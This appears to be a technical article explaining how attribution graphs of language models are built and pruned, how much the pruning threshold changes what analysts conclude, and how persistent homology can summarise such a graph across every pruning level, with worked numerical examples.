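# Threshold-free topological summaries of attribution graphs in language models

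## Attribution graphs and how they are pruned

An attribution graph shows the steps a language model takes to produce its next word on one prompt. Its nodes are pieces of the model's internal activity, and its weighted arrows record how much each piece contributes to the others and to the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks through their internal parts, use these graphs to form hypotheses about how a model does a task. The full graph is far too large to read, so analysts prune it to the nodes and arrows that matter most, which requires choosing a threshold for how much to keep. A threshold-free topological summary avoids that choice by describing the graph's shape at every pruning level. The usual tool is persistent homology, a method from topology that tracks connected pieces and loops as the threshold changes.

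### Features and transcoders

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Most current models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to that vector twice. First, an attention block brings in information from earlier positions. Then a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the information at that single position.

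*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper that gave attribution graphs their present form, uses features rather than MLP neurons as the units of the graph. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, probably because a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, and a graph of such neurons is hard to label. A feature is a unit that a second network extracts from the model's activations. It is inactive on most text, and when active it often corresponds to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or the topic of basketball.

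That second network is a transcoder. It takes the input of an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output by way of a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write the two steps as

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ′ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where h is the MLP's input, z the list of feature activations, f a function that sets low values to zero, and ĥ′ the estimate of the MLP's output. The matrices W and vectors b are what training adjusts, with a penalty on the error of the estimate and usually another on the amount of activity in z. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen use for Qwen-3, a family of open models, have 163,840 features each.

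A per-layer transcoder approximates one MLP. Ameisen and colleagues prefer cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the output of every MLP from that layer on. One feature can then replace a chain of near-copies across layers. They trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only about a hundred features are active at each token position.

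The nodes can also be MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace circuits directly on neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are close relatives of transcoders. Analysts still need to prune the graph, whichever units they pick.

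### The local replacement model

Putting transcoders in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model, and it is an imperfect copy. The best one for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (The test was a hard one: Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original predicts correctly but with less than 80% confidence.)

To study a single prompt, they make the copy's outputs match the original model's exactly on that prompt. They add an error term to each transcoder's estimate, equal to the MLP's true output minus the estimate. They also freeze the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalisation steps at their values on that prompt. The attention patterns set how much each position draws on each earlier one, and the denominators rescale the residual stream. The result is called the local replacement model.

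Freezing leaves only multiplication and addition between the output of one feature and the input of the next, so one feature's contribution to another can be computed exactly. The result is exact only locally. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. Two models can also produce the same outputs through different mechanisms, and freezing the attention patterns leaves unexplained why the model attended where it did.

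### Nodes and edges

The graph has four kinds of node:

- token nodes, one for each token of the prompt;
- feature nodes, each of which is one active feature at one position, so that a feature active on two tokens gives two nodes;
- error nodes, which carry the error terms and have no incoming edges, since nothing in the replacement model accounts for them;
- logit nodes, one for each candidate next token (a logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability).

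An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t).

Here a_s is the activation of the source on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the amount by which the target's input would change per unit of that activation, with the frozen parts held fixed. The weight w(s→t) sums the effects of every linear route between the two nodes, including routes within the residual stream and routes through attention heads to later positions. For token and error nodes, the token's embedding vector or the error vector replaces the activated feature. Edge weights can be positive or negative, and the weights of the edges into a feature sum to its total input before the function f applies. One backward pass through the frozen model, starting from a target, gives all the edges into it. Edges run only from earlier computation to later, so the graph has no cycles.

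Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, asked Gemma-2 2B, an open model from Google, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The attribution graph contained a group of Texas features on the path from "Dallas" to the answer "Austin". They multiplied the activations of these features by −4 and set California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original values. The model's most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

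### The pruning algorithm

That example is readable only because most of the graph has been pruned. Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges. Their algorithm removes nodes first and then edges, using a quantity called influence for both steps.

The algorithm starts with a matrix A whose entry in row t and column s is the weight of the edge from s to t. It replaces every entry with its absolute value, so an edge that suppresses its target counts as much as one that excites it. It then divides each row by its sum, so that each entry is the fraction of a target's input that comes from one source. The fractions for any target with inputs add up to 1.

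A node can also act on the output through intermediaries. The share that travels along a path is the product of the fractions on its edges. The matrix A² holds the sums of these products over all two-step paths, A³ over all three-step paths, and so on. Adding them up gives

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because the graph has no cycles. The influence of a node is its entry in B for each logit node, multiplied by that logit's probability and summed over the logits. (The published pseudocode multiplies B by the logit probabilities directly. Since rows stand for targets, anyone working it by hand must transpose B first.)

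For the node cut, the algorithm keeps the most influential nodes until their combined influence reaches about 80% of the total. For the edge cut, it normalises the surviving graph again and recomputes influence. It then scores each edge by multiplying its normalised weight by the influence of its target, or by the target's probability if the target is a logit node. It keeps the highest-scoring edges until they make up about 98% of the total score.

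Influence is a reasonable measure to rank by. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. Influence predicted the size of the change better than the direct edge to the logit, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the measured effect of switching off the source was 0.72.

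### A worked example

An example graph with invented weights has four nodes: the token "Dallas", a Texas feature, a say-Austin feature that promotes the output "Austin", and the logit for "Austin". The logit has weight 1; any other probability would scale all the influences equally. Dallas feeds Texas with weight 5 and say-Austin with weight −1. Texas feeds say-Austin with weight 4 and the logit with weight 1. Say-Austin feeds the logit with weight 3.

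After absolute values and normalisation, Texas takes all its input from Dallas. Say-Austin takes 0.8 of its input from Texas and 0.2 from Dallas, and the logit takes 0.75 from say-Austin and 0.25 from Texas. The influences follow by adding up paths:

- say-Austin: 0.75;
- Texas: 0.25 directly, plus 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 through say-Austin, which makes 0.85;
- Dallas: 0.25 through Texas alone, 0.60 through Texas and say-Austin, and 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 through say-Austin alone, which makes 1.00.

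These sum to 2.60, more than 1, because the same flow is counted at every node it passes through. This is one reason to treat "80% of the influence" as a loose description, which Ameisen and colleagues offer only "very roughly speaking".

Dallas holds 38% of the total, Texas 33% and say-Austin 29%, so the running totals are 38%, 71% and 100%. The published pseudocode keeps nodes whose running total is at most 80%, so it would drop say-Austin and the route that supplied three quarters of the logit's input. Hanna and Ameisen describe the rule as taking the smallest set of top nodes that reaches 80%, which would keep say-Austin. The two versions differ by about one node, which is negligible in a graph with thousands of nodes.

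Suppose all four nodes stay. The edge scores are then as follows.

| Edge | Raw weight | Share of target's input | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 5 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 33% |
| say-Austin → logit | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 62% |
| Texas → say-Austin | 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 85% |
| Texas → logit | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 94% |
| Dallas → say-Austin | −1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 100% |

Pruning edges at a threshold of 80% leaves a chain from Dallas to Texas to say-Austin to the logit. At 90%, the graph also includes the direct edge from Texas to the logit, which creates a loop if edge direction is ignored. At 98%, it also includes the inhibitory edge from Dallas, and there are two loops. An analyst who saw only the 80% graph would describe a sequential computation, while one who saw the 98% graph would describe parallel routes and would need the original edge signs to see that one edge counteracts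 the others.

### Who chooses the level

Ameisen and colleagues report that pruning with the default thresholds typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, though the exact figures depend on prompt length. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. They write that the choice of thresholds "is arbitrary and was chosen manually" to balance preserving important paths against making the graph small enough to interpret.

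Other analysts choose different levels. The sample code of Hanna and colleagues cuts edges at 95%, where the original default is 98%, and the Dallas graph they link to opens at a node level of 0.6. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) set the node level at 0.7 for one experiment, which left about 585 features per graph, and at 0.4 for others, which left 40 to 80 nodes. A practical reason to prune heavily is that, by their account, fully annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours. People have measured how much such changes alter the conclusions.

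Some selection happens before the graph is pruned. To save memory, Hanna and Ameisen compute edges for at most the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, and they include only enough logits to cover 95% of the next-token probability, up to ten. Even earlier, the sparsity penalty in transcoder training reduces the number of active features. In a 2025 review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues advise training transcoders to be about five to ten times less sparse than the final graph should be, then pruning the graph to the intended sparsity. A summary that covers every pruning level therefore still depends on these earlier choices.

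### Tools and models in 2026

Most public work uses circuit-tracer, the open-source library that Hanna and colleagues describe. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme built it with the non-profit Decode Research, and Anthropic announced its release in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Its PyPI page, *circuit-tracer*, lists ready-made transcoders for Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The Gemma 3 transcoders belong to Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools from Google DeepMind (2025). The April 2026 version added support for transcoders trained on Llama-3 8B Instruct (Decode Research, *Releases*). In principle the library now works with any model in the widely used Transformers format, but only if someone has trained transcoders for it. The default pruning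 thresholds are still 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges.

People who do not want to run code can use Neuronpedia, a public website that generates graphs on request and lets users adjust the pruning level. It began with Gemma-2 2B and later added Qwen-3 4B. By the time of the 2025 review, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the site. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) announced graphs for Gemma 3 in January, and *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) added graphs for Qwen-3 1.7B, with extra nodes for attention, in April.

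Each of those graphs yields a family of graphs, one for each setting of the two cuts, and an analyst normally looks at only one of them. The four-node example yielded three distinct graphs under the edge cut alone. A real graph, with millions of edges, yields too many to inspect one by one, so it would be useful to describe the whole family at once.

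## How much the pruning level matters, and remedies without topology

### One graph at several levels

A modest change in the pruning level can change the size of an attribution graph severalfold. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at four node thresholds, which left 236 nodes at 0.95, 137 at 0.9, 55 at the default of 0.8 and 27 at 0.7. They also computed a completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, treating pruned nodes as unexplained. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.7 removed almost nine tenths of the nodes and reduced the score by a third, from 0.87 to 0.58.

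Graphs pruned at the same level can still differ in size. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the default cuts of 80% and 98% to FLUX.1 [schnell], an image generator that processes image and text in separate streams. The median pruned graph had 310 nodes for targets in the image stream and 493 for targets in the text stream. A few features carry most of the influence in the image stream, so fewer nodes are needed to reach 80%. The graphs for two prompts to a language model would differ in the same way if influence were spread more evenly in one than in the other.

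The pruning level also affects which pruning method looks best. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) kept between 50 and 800 feature nodes per prompt and measured how far the output distribution moved from the original model's, using KL divergence (lower is better). Its main task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". On Gemma-2 2B, one method ranked features by replacing each in turn and observing the effect, and another used gradients. At 50 features, the replacement method had a divergence of 0.81 and the gradient method 0.91. At 800 features, the figures were 0.64 and 0.15. Other features usually compensate when one is replaced, so only about 185 features per prompt had any measurable effect, and the replacement method ordered the rest more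 or less at random.

Small graphs also reproduced little of the behaviour. With the gradient ranking, 50 features recovered an average of 29% of Gemma's preference for the right name, and 800 recovered 90%. A graph that a person can read in full may therefore leave out most of what produced the answer.

### Consensus across settings

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, treats the choice of level as a source of uncertainty and tries to measure it. The method computes the attribution graph once and prunes it at B different settings. Each edge e then gets a stability score,

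s(e) = (number of pruned graphs that contain e) / B.

An edge kept at every setting scores 1, and the edges with that score form the strict consensus circuit. Lowering the required score to τ gives a larger circuit. The extra computation takes milliseconds because the slow attribution step runs only once.

Parekh tested the method on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B with short prompts, mostly factual ones such as "The capital of France is". The quality measure is influence retained, the fraction of the full graph's influence on the output that remains when only the kept edges count. One representative run with three settings gave these results:

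| Graph | Edges | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|
| Node threshold 0.6, edge threshold 0.95 | 625 | 0.78 |
| Node threshold 0.8, edge threshold 0.98 | 6,917 | 0.88 |
| Node threshold 0.9, edge threshold 0.99 | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| Union of the three | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| Strict consensus | 625 | 0.78 |
| Union cut to its 625 most influential edges | 625 | 0.73 |

(Parekh labels the 625-edge setting "loose" and the 25,478-edge one "strict". Here a tighter setting is one that keeps fewer edges.)

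Parekh emphasises that the consensus is about 40 times smaller than the union and retains more influence than the union cut to the same size. Over 20 prompts, it retained 0.83 of the influence on average. But in the representative run, the 625 consensus edges carried 47% of the union's influence, and another 6,214 edges that appeared in only one or two of the graphs carried 45%. Parekh calls these contingent edges and suggests reporting them as possible alternative pathways.

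### When the pruned graphs are nested

The consensus and the tightest pruning both have 625 edges. Their edge counts always match when the pruned graphs are nested, meaning each graph contains all the edges of the next tighter one. The edges common to all the graphs are then the edges of the smallest graph, and the union of the graphs is the largest graph.

The reported sizes show that the three graphs were nested. A 625-edge consensus means every edge of the tightest graph also appears in the other two. When Parekh left out the tightest setting, the consensus grew to 6,917 edges, so the middle graph lies entirely within the largest.

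Several other results then follow from the three sizes alone. The stability score must be 1 for 625 edges, 2/3 for 6,292 and 1/3 for 18,561. The last group is 72.8% of the union, which is the share that Parekh reports as having low stability and proposes to flag as uncertain. Parekh also reports that the graphs overlap little. For each pair, the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two graphs ranges from 0.025 to 0.27. For nested graphs, this ratio is the smaller size divided by the larger, and 625/25,478 and 6,917/25,478 give the same two figures. The overlap is low because the graphs differ in size, not because their edges are ranked differently.

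In a further check, the consensus retained at least as much influence as the worst single graph on all 20 prompts, but a consensus that equals the smallest graph cannot fail this check. The consensus also scored higher than the trimmed union, 0.78 against 0.73, but this suggests only that cutting nodes first and then edges is a better way to choose 625 edges than ranking all the edges at once.

In this run, the analyst still had to make an arbitrary choice, because the tightest setting in the ensemble determined the consensus. With a different set of three settings, starting from thresholds of 0.65 and 0.94, the consensus had 887 edges.

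Nesting can fail when the node threshold changes, because the algorithm recomputes edge scores after removing nodes. In an invented example, features A and B each supply half of the output's input. B gets a tenth of its input from A and the rest from feature C. The influences are 0.55 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.45 for C, so a node cut at 70% keeps A and B and removes C. A then supplies all of B's remaining input. The three remaining edges each score 0.5, and an edge cut at 95% keeps them all. If the node cut also keeps C, the edge from A to B scores only 0.05 and the edge from C to B scores 0.45, so the same 95% cut drops the edge from A to B. The two graphs have three edges each but share only two, so their consensus is smaller than either graph.

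This appears to have happened in Parekh's larger ensemble, which combined five node thresholds with five edge thresholds for 25 settings. The tightest graph in the grid had 625 edges, but the strict consensus had only 180 and retained 0.72 of the influence. At least 445 of the tightest graph's edges must therefore each be missing from at least one other graph. The consensus is useful here because it removes edges whose apparent importance depended on which other nodes had been pruned.

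The analyst must still decide how many of the graphs an edge has to appear in. Requiring at least half of the 25 graphs kept 1,588 edges and 0.82 of the influence, while requiring at least a fifth kept 8,178 edges and 0.90. The stability score is arguably more useful than any single consensus circuit. When the graphs are nested, the score gives a coarse record of the pruning level at which each edge enters.

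### The patching test

Influence retained is calculated from the graph, so Parekh also ran an experiment on the language models themselves. For each of 20 prompts, Parekh set a random half of the model's internal states (each belonging to one layer and one token position) to zero, then restored some of them from an undisturbed run and measured how far the logit of the original answer recovered.

Restoring states that corresponded to consensus nodes raised the logit by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for randomly chosen states and 1.6 for non-consensus states matched for layer and position type. The consensus states raised it more than the random ones on 18 prompts (p = 0.0004) and more than the matched ones on 17 (p = 0.0026).

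The result was weaker when Parekh instead replaced half of the states with states from another prompt. The average recovery was 7.3 for the consensus, 3.5 for random states and 0.4 for matched states. The consensus beat random states on only 12 of the 20 prompts and matched states on only 13, and neither result is statistically significant.

These experiments are reasonable evidence that the consensus picks out places in the model that matter for the answer, but they do not test whether agreement across settings is the reason. The controls came from outside the consensus. A better control would have been the nodes of one tightly pruned graph, which are the same as the consensus nodes when the graphs are nested.

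### Averaging over circuit sizes

Another remedy is to evaluate a method at many graph sizes and combine the results. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, does this for methods that search for circuits, the parts of a model responsible for a task. These circuits consist mostly of attention heads and MLPs rather than transcoder features, but researchers must still choose where to cut them.

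The benchmark rests on faithfulness, which it defines as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that would be correct for an altered prompt. N is the full model and C is the circuit, which Mueller and colleagues test by replacing everything outside it with its values from the altered prompt. In ∅, every component is replaced this way. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit recovers none of this difference, and 1 means it matches the full model.

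Let C_k be the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a share k of the model's edges. The two integrated measures are

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher values are better. It suits a search for components that help the model answer correctly. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is the best value. It suits a search for everything that affects the answer, including components that work against it. Mueller and colleagues approximate both areas by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joining the points with straight lines.

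The following points are made up to show the calculation:

| Share of edges kept | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each interval contributes its width times the average of its two end values:

CPR = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.05 = 0.93

CMD = 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.15

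If faithfulness never exceeded 1, the two would add up to 1. They add up to more here because the circuit with half of the edges favors the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. This is common, since a circuit can leave out components that reduce the full model's preference for that answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists a CPR of 3.20 among its benchmark results.

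The measures separate good methods from bad ones. On the IOI task, the best method overall, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each edge, had a CMD between 0.01 and 0.04 on the four models tested. Random circuits scored between 0.69 and 0.75. CMD is 0.75 if faithfulness stays at 0 until half of the edges are included and then rises linearly to 1.

Later entrants improved on some of these scores without topology. Arad and colleagues describe one team that averaged the edge scores of several methods. Another team recomputed edge scores on resampled training data and dropped the edges whose sign kept changing. Like Parekh's test, this checks stability, but it varies the data instead of the threshold. The team's full method, which also selected edges differently, had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI with GPT-2, against 0.03 for the earlier gradient method. On multiple-choice questions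 with Llama-3.1 8B it did much worse, with 0.45 against 0.14.

Integrating removes the need to choose one size, but it requires choosing how to weight the sizes. Because k is on a linear scale, circuits with more than half of the model's edges make up half of the range. In the made-up example, that half contributes 0.525 of the 0.93. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges contribute at most 0.01 to CMD, as long as faithfulness stays between 0 and 1. With the default settings, an attribution graph keeps about one edge in 500, so the levels that analysts look at would barely affect a measure weighted like this.

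### How the output recovers as a subgraph grows

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) examine small subgraphs in more detail. They measure how much of a model's output a subgraph of a given size can reproduce, using ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and about 5,000 Wikipedia passages. The edges of their graph are the individual contributions of attention heads, MLPs and residual connections at each token position.

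Kervadec and colleagues' method, s-Trace, starts at the final output and works backwards. At each step it adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the subgraph. An edge's score is the size of the vector it carries, as a fraction of everything that enters the same node. The method never removes an edge, so the subgraphs are nested. Kervadec and colleagues tested subgraphs of 26 sizes, from 0.001% to 80% of the edges. For each size, they set all the other edges to zero and compared the resulting output distribution with the original.

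Kervadec and colleagues found that the error falls steeply as the subgraph grows from about 0.01% to 1% of the edges, then slowly. At around 0.1%, the subgraph is typically enough to recover the most likely next token, and at 1% it reproduces 40% to 60% of the probability mass. Beyond that, each further equal gain in probability mass multiplies the number of edges needed by a roughly constant factor. They suggest 0.1% as a rough lower limit for a faithful circuit, but the curve has no point at which the subgraph is complete.

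The subgraph's composition changes as it grows. Below 0.01%, almost all of its edges are in the last layers. At 0.1%, early and early-middle layers supply about 80% of the edges, and the share from later layers then rises again. Two analysts who stopped at different sizes could therefore disagree about where in the model the computation takes place.

Kervadec and colleagues also reduce each curve to one number, the area under the error curve, to measure how much computation an input needs. This area tends to be larger when the model is uncertain (its average correlation with output entropy is 0.22) and smaller when the predicted word is common. The area also depends on the scale of the size axis. They describe the axis as logarithmic, but their formula uses size itself, which puts most of the weight on large subgraphs.

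The percentages depend on the scoring rule. Vector size is an easily computed proxy for causal importance, and Kervadec and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on the size of the smallest faithful subgraph. They adapted information flow routes, a method that did poorly in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, scoring worse than random selection on IOI for two of the four models. Kervadec and colleagues changed the scoring rule, and their version beat a random baseline at every size they tried, but a better ranking might reach the same fidelity with far fewer edges.

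### What a curve over levels leaves out

Faithfulness curves and their areas measure how well the kept parts reproduce the output. Edge counts and influence retained measure how much the pruning keeps, and none of these quantities describes how the parts connect.

Chen and colleagues give an example from the IOI task, where one feature responds to the "and" in "Arthur and Ruby" and links the two names. Their pruned graph includes this feature with a budget of 100 features but loses it with a budget of 50. Across the whole task, halving the budget raised the average error on Gemma-2 2B only from 0.73 to 0.82 with their best ranking, and these averages don't show that the graph lost a grammatical link.

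Two small invented graphs show the problem more exactly. In both, the output takes 0.6 of its input from feature B and 0.4 from feature D. In the first graph, B takes all its input from token A, and D takes all its input from token C. In the second, B and D both take all their input from A. The edge scores in each graph are 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, so every edge threshold keeps the same number of edges and the same share of the total score in both. But the mechanisms differ: the first graph has two independent routes that meet only at the output, while the second has a single source that splits into two routes that rejoin. Removing A would cut off one route in the first graph and both in the second. Telling the graphs apart at every level requires recording which edges join separate pieces and which close a loop.

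## What persistent homology records about a weighted graph

Persistent homology adds the edges of a weighted graph one at a time, in order of weight, and records the weight at which each edge joins two separate pieces or closes a loop.

### Adding edges from strongest to weakest

As an example, a graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas might have five nodes: the tokens "Dallas" and "capital", a Texas feature, a "say a capital" feature that promotes the names of capitals, and the output "Austin". Its six edges have invented weights between 0 and 1 and, for simplicity, no direction.

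For a threshold t, let G_t be the graph made of all five nodes and every edge with a weight of at least t. Lowering t from 1 to 0 only adds edges, so each graph contains all the earlier ones. This nested sequence is called a filtration. Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, note that researchers working with graphs usually add the edges with the highest weights first, whereas methods for point clouds start with the shortest distances.

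| Threshold | Edge added | Effect | Components | Independent loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | none | | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Dallas – Texas | joins two pieces | 4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | capital – "say a capital" | joins two pieces | 3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Texas – Austin | joins two pieces | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | "say a capital" – Austin | joins two pieces | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Dallas – Austin | closes a loop | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | Texas – "say a capital" | closes a loop | 1 | 2 |

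Pruning this graph at 0.55 leaves two pieces, one about the state and one about naming a capital, and only the state piece contains the answer. At 0.4 the two pieces meet at "Austin", and at 0.25 a second route from Dallas to Austin appears. The table covers all of these pruned graphs because nothing changes between one listed threshold and the next.

### The barcode

A barcode presents the same history as a list of bars, one for each component or loop. A bar's birth and death are the thresholds at which its component or loop appears and disappears. H0 bars represent components, and H1 bars represent loops. Because the threshold falls, births here have higher values than deaths.

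| Part | Birth | Death | Length | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Dallas and Texas join |
| H0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | capital and "say a capital" join |
| H0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Austin joins Dallas and Texas |
| H0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | the last two pieces join |
| H0 | 1.0 | never | | one piece remains |
| H1 | 0.3 | never | | Dallas – Austin closes a loop |
| H1 | 0.2 | never | | Texas – "say a capital" closes a loop |

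A persistence diagram shows the same list as points, with birth on one axis and death on the other.

When two components merge, one bar ends and the other continues. The usual rule is that the younger component's bar ends, and *GEFL* (2024), a paper on classifying graphs, applies it by comparing the two birth values. In the example, all the nodes enter at 1.0, so the birth values are equal and the barcode is the same whichever bar ends.

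Ballester and colleagues describe another convention, in which a node enters with its first edge. Dallas and Texas would then appear and merge at the same moment, which gives a bar of length zero. The only finite bar of nonzero length would belong to the capital piece, from 0.8 to 0.5. The four deaths would still be 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5.

The loops never die because edges never leave the filtration and a bare graph has nothing that could fill a loop in. (Some versions of the method fill in triangles, which ends some of the H1 bars.)

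### Betti numbers and Betti curves

The Betti number β0 is the number of components at a given threshold, and β1 is the number of independent loops. The last two columns of the first table list these values. Plotting them against the threshold gives two step functions, called the Betti curves.

As edges are added, the curve for the number of components never rises and the curve for the number of loops never falls. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Exact topological inference of the resting-state brain networks in twins* by considering a single edge. Adding it either joins two components, which reduces their number by one, or connects two nodes already in the same component, which creates exactly one new loop.

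Counting edges in this way also gives a formula for the loops. Suppose a graph has V nodes, E edges and C components. It started as V separate components, so V − C of its edges must have merged two pieces. The other edges each closed a loop, and so

β1 = E − (V − C) = E − V + C.

The complete example has 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 independent loops.

The graph contains three loops, but only two are independent. The three are the triangle of Dallas, Texas and Austin; the triangle of Texas, "say a capital" and Austin; and the four-sided loop around both. In homology, a cycle is a set of edges with an even number meeting at every node, and the sum of two cycles is the set of edges that belong to exactly one of them. Adding the triangles cancels their shared edge, Texas – Austin, and leaves the four-sided loop. Any two of the loops therefore determine the third, and the dimension of H1 is 2.

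The Dallas triangle reflects two routes from "Dallas" to the answer, one direct and one through Texas. Such loops are not feedback, since an attribution graph has no directed cycles.

*Randomly Weighted d-complexes* (Skraba, Thoppe and Yogeshwaran, 2017) shows that the area under a Betti curve equals the total length of the finite bars, if β0 counts only components beyond the first. In the example, the bars have a total length of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.2, and the area is 4 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.2.

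A barcode generally contains more information than the Betti curves because it also pairs each birth with a death. For a bare graph whose nodes all enter at the start, however, the barcode and the two Betti curves contain the same information, because every component has the same birth and no loop has a death.

### The union-find algorithm

To compute the barcode, a program only has to decide, for each edge, whether its two ends are already in the same component. The standard tool is a data structure called union-find. It stores each component as a tree of pointers that all lead to one representative node, the root. The algorithm has four steps:

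1. Sort the edges from strongest to weakest.
2. Make every node the root of its own component.
3. Take the next edge and follow the pointers from each of its ends to a root.
4. If the roots differ, record an H0 death at the edge's weight and point one root to the other. If they are the same, record an H1 birth. Return to step 3 until no edges remain.

When the algorithm reaches Dallas – Austin at 0.3, both ends lead to the same root, so the edge closes a loop.

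*Cluster-Persistence for Weighted Graphs* (2023) states that the computation takes O(E × α(V)) time once the edges are sorted. The inverse Ackermann function α is at most 4 for any graph a computer could store. Sorting takes longer, so the total time is O(E log E), which is fast enough for an unpruned attribution graph with millions of edges.

The procedure is older than persistent homology. Statisticians know it as single-linkage clustering, which repeatedly merges the two closest groups. In graph theory it is Kruskal's algorithm for finding a spanning tree.

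### H0 deaths are the weights of a spanning tree

A spanning tree of a connected graph with V nodes is a set of V − 1 edges that connects all the nodes without forming a loop. A maximum spanning tree is one with the largest possible total weight. The edges that merge components in the filtration are exactly the edges of a maximum spanning tree, as *Untangling Force-Directed Layouts Using Persistent Homology* (2022) explains for the same strongest-first order.

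The proof relies on the fact that if all the weights differ and the nodes are divided into two groups, the strongest edge between the groups must be in the maximum spanning tree. If a spanning tree leaves this edge out, adding it creates a loop that must cross between the groups again through a weaker edge. Removing the weaker edge gives a heavier spanning tree, so the original was not the maximum. *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) gives the corresponding argument for minimum spanning trees and shortest edges.

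An edge that merges two components during the filtration is the strongest edge leaving either of them, since a stronger one would have merged that component earlier. It must therefore be in the maximum spanning tree. There are V − 1 mergers and V − 1 tree edges, so the merging edges are exactly the tree edges.

In the example, the tree consists of the edges with weights 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, for a total of 2.8. The tree also gives the threshold at which any two nodes become connected, which is the weight of the weakest edge on the tree path between them. The path from Dallas to "capital" runs through Texas, Austin and "say a capital", and its weakest edge has weight 0.5. The route that skips Austin is shorter but includes an edge with weight 0.2.

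Skraba and colleagues prove a more general version for shapes of any dimension. Their result implies that filling in triangles changes when loops die, but not the weights at which they appear. The H0 part also applies to point clouds. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, use it to interpret the H0 barcode of a language model's internal states as the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree.

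### How much the barcode adds to the edge weights

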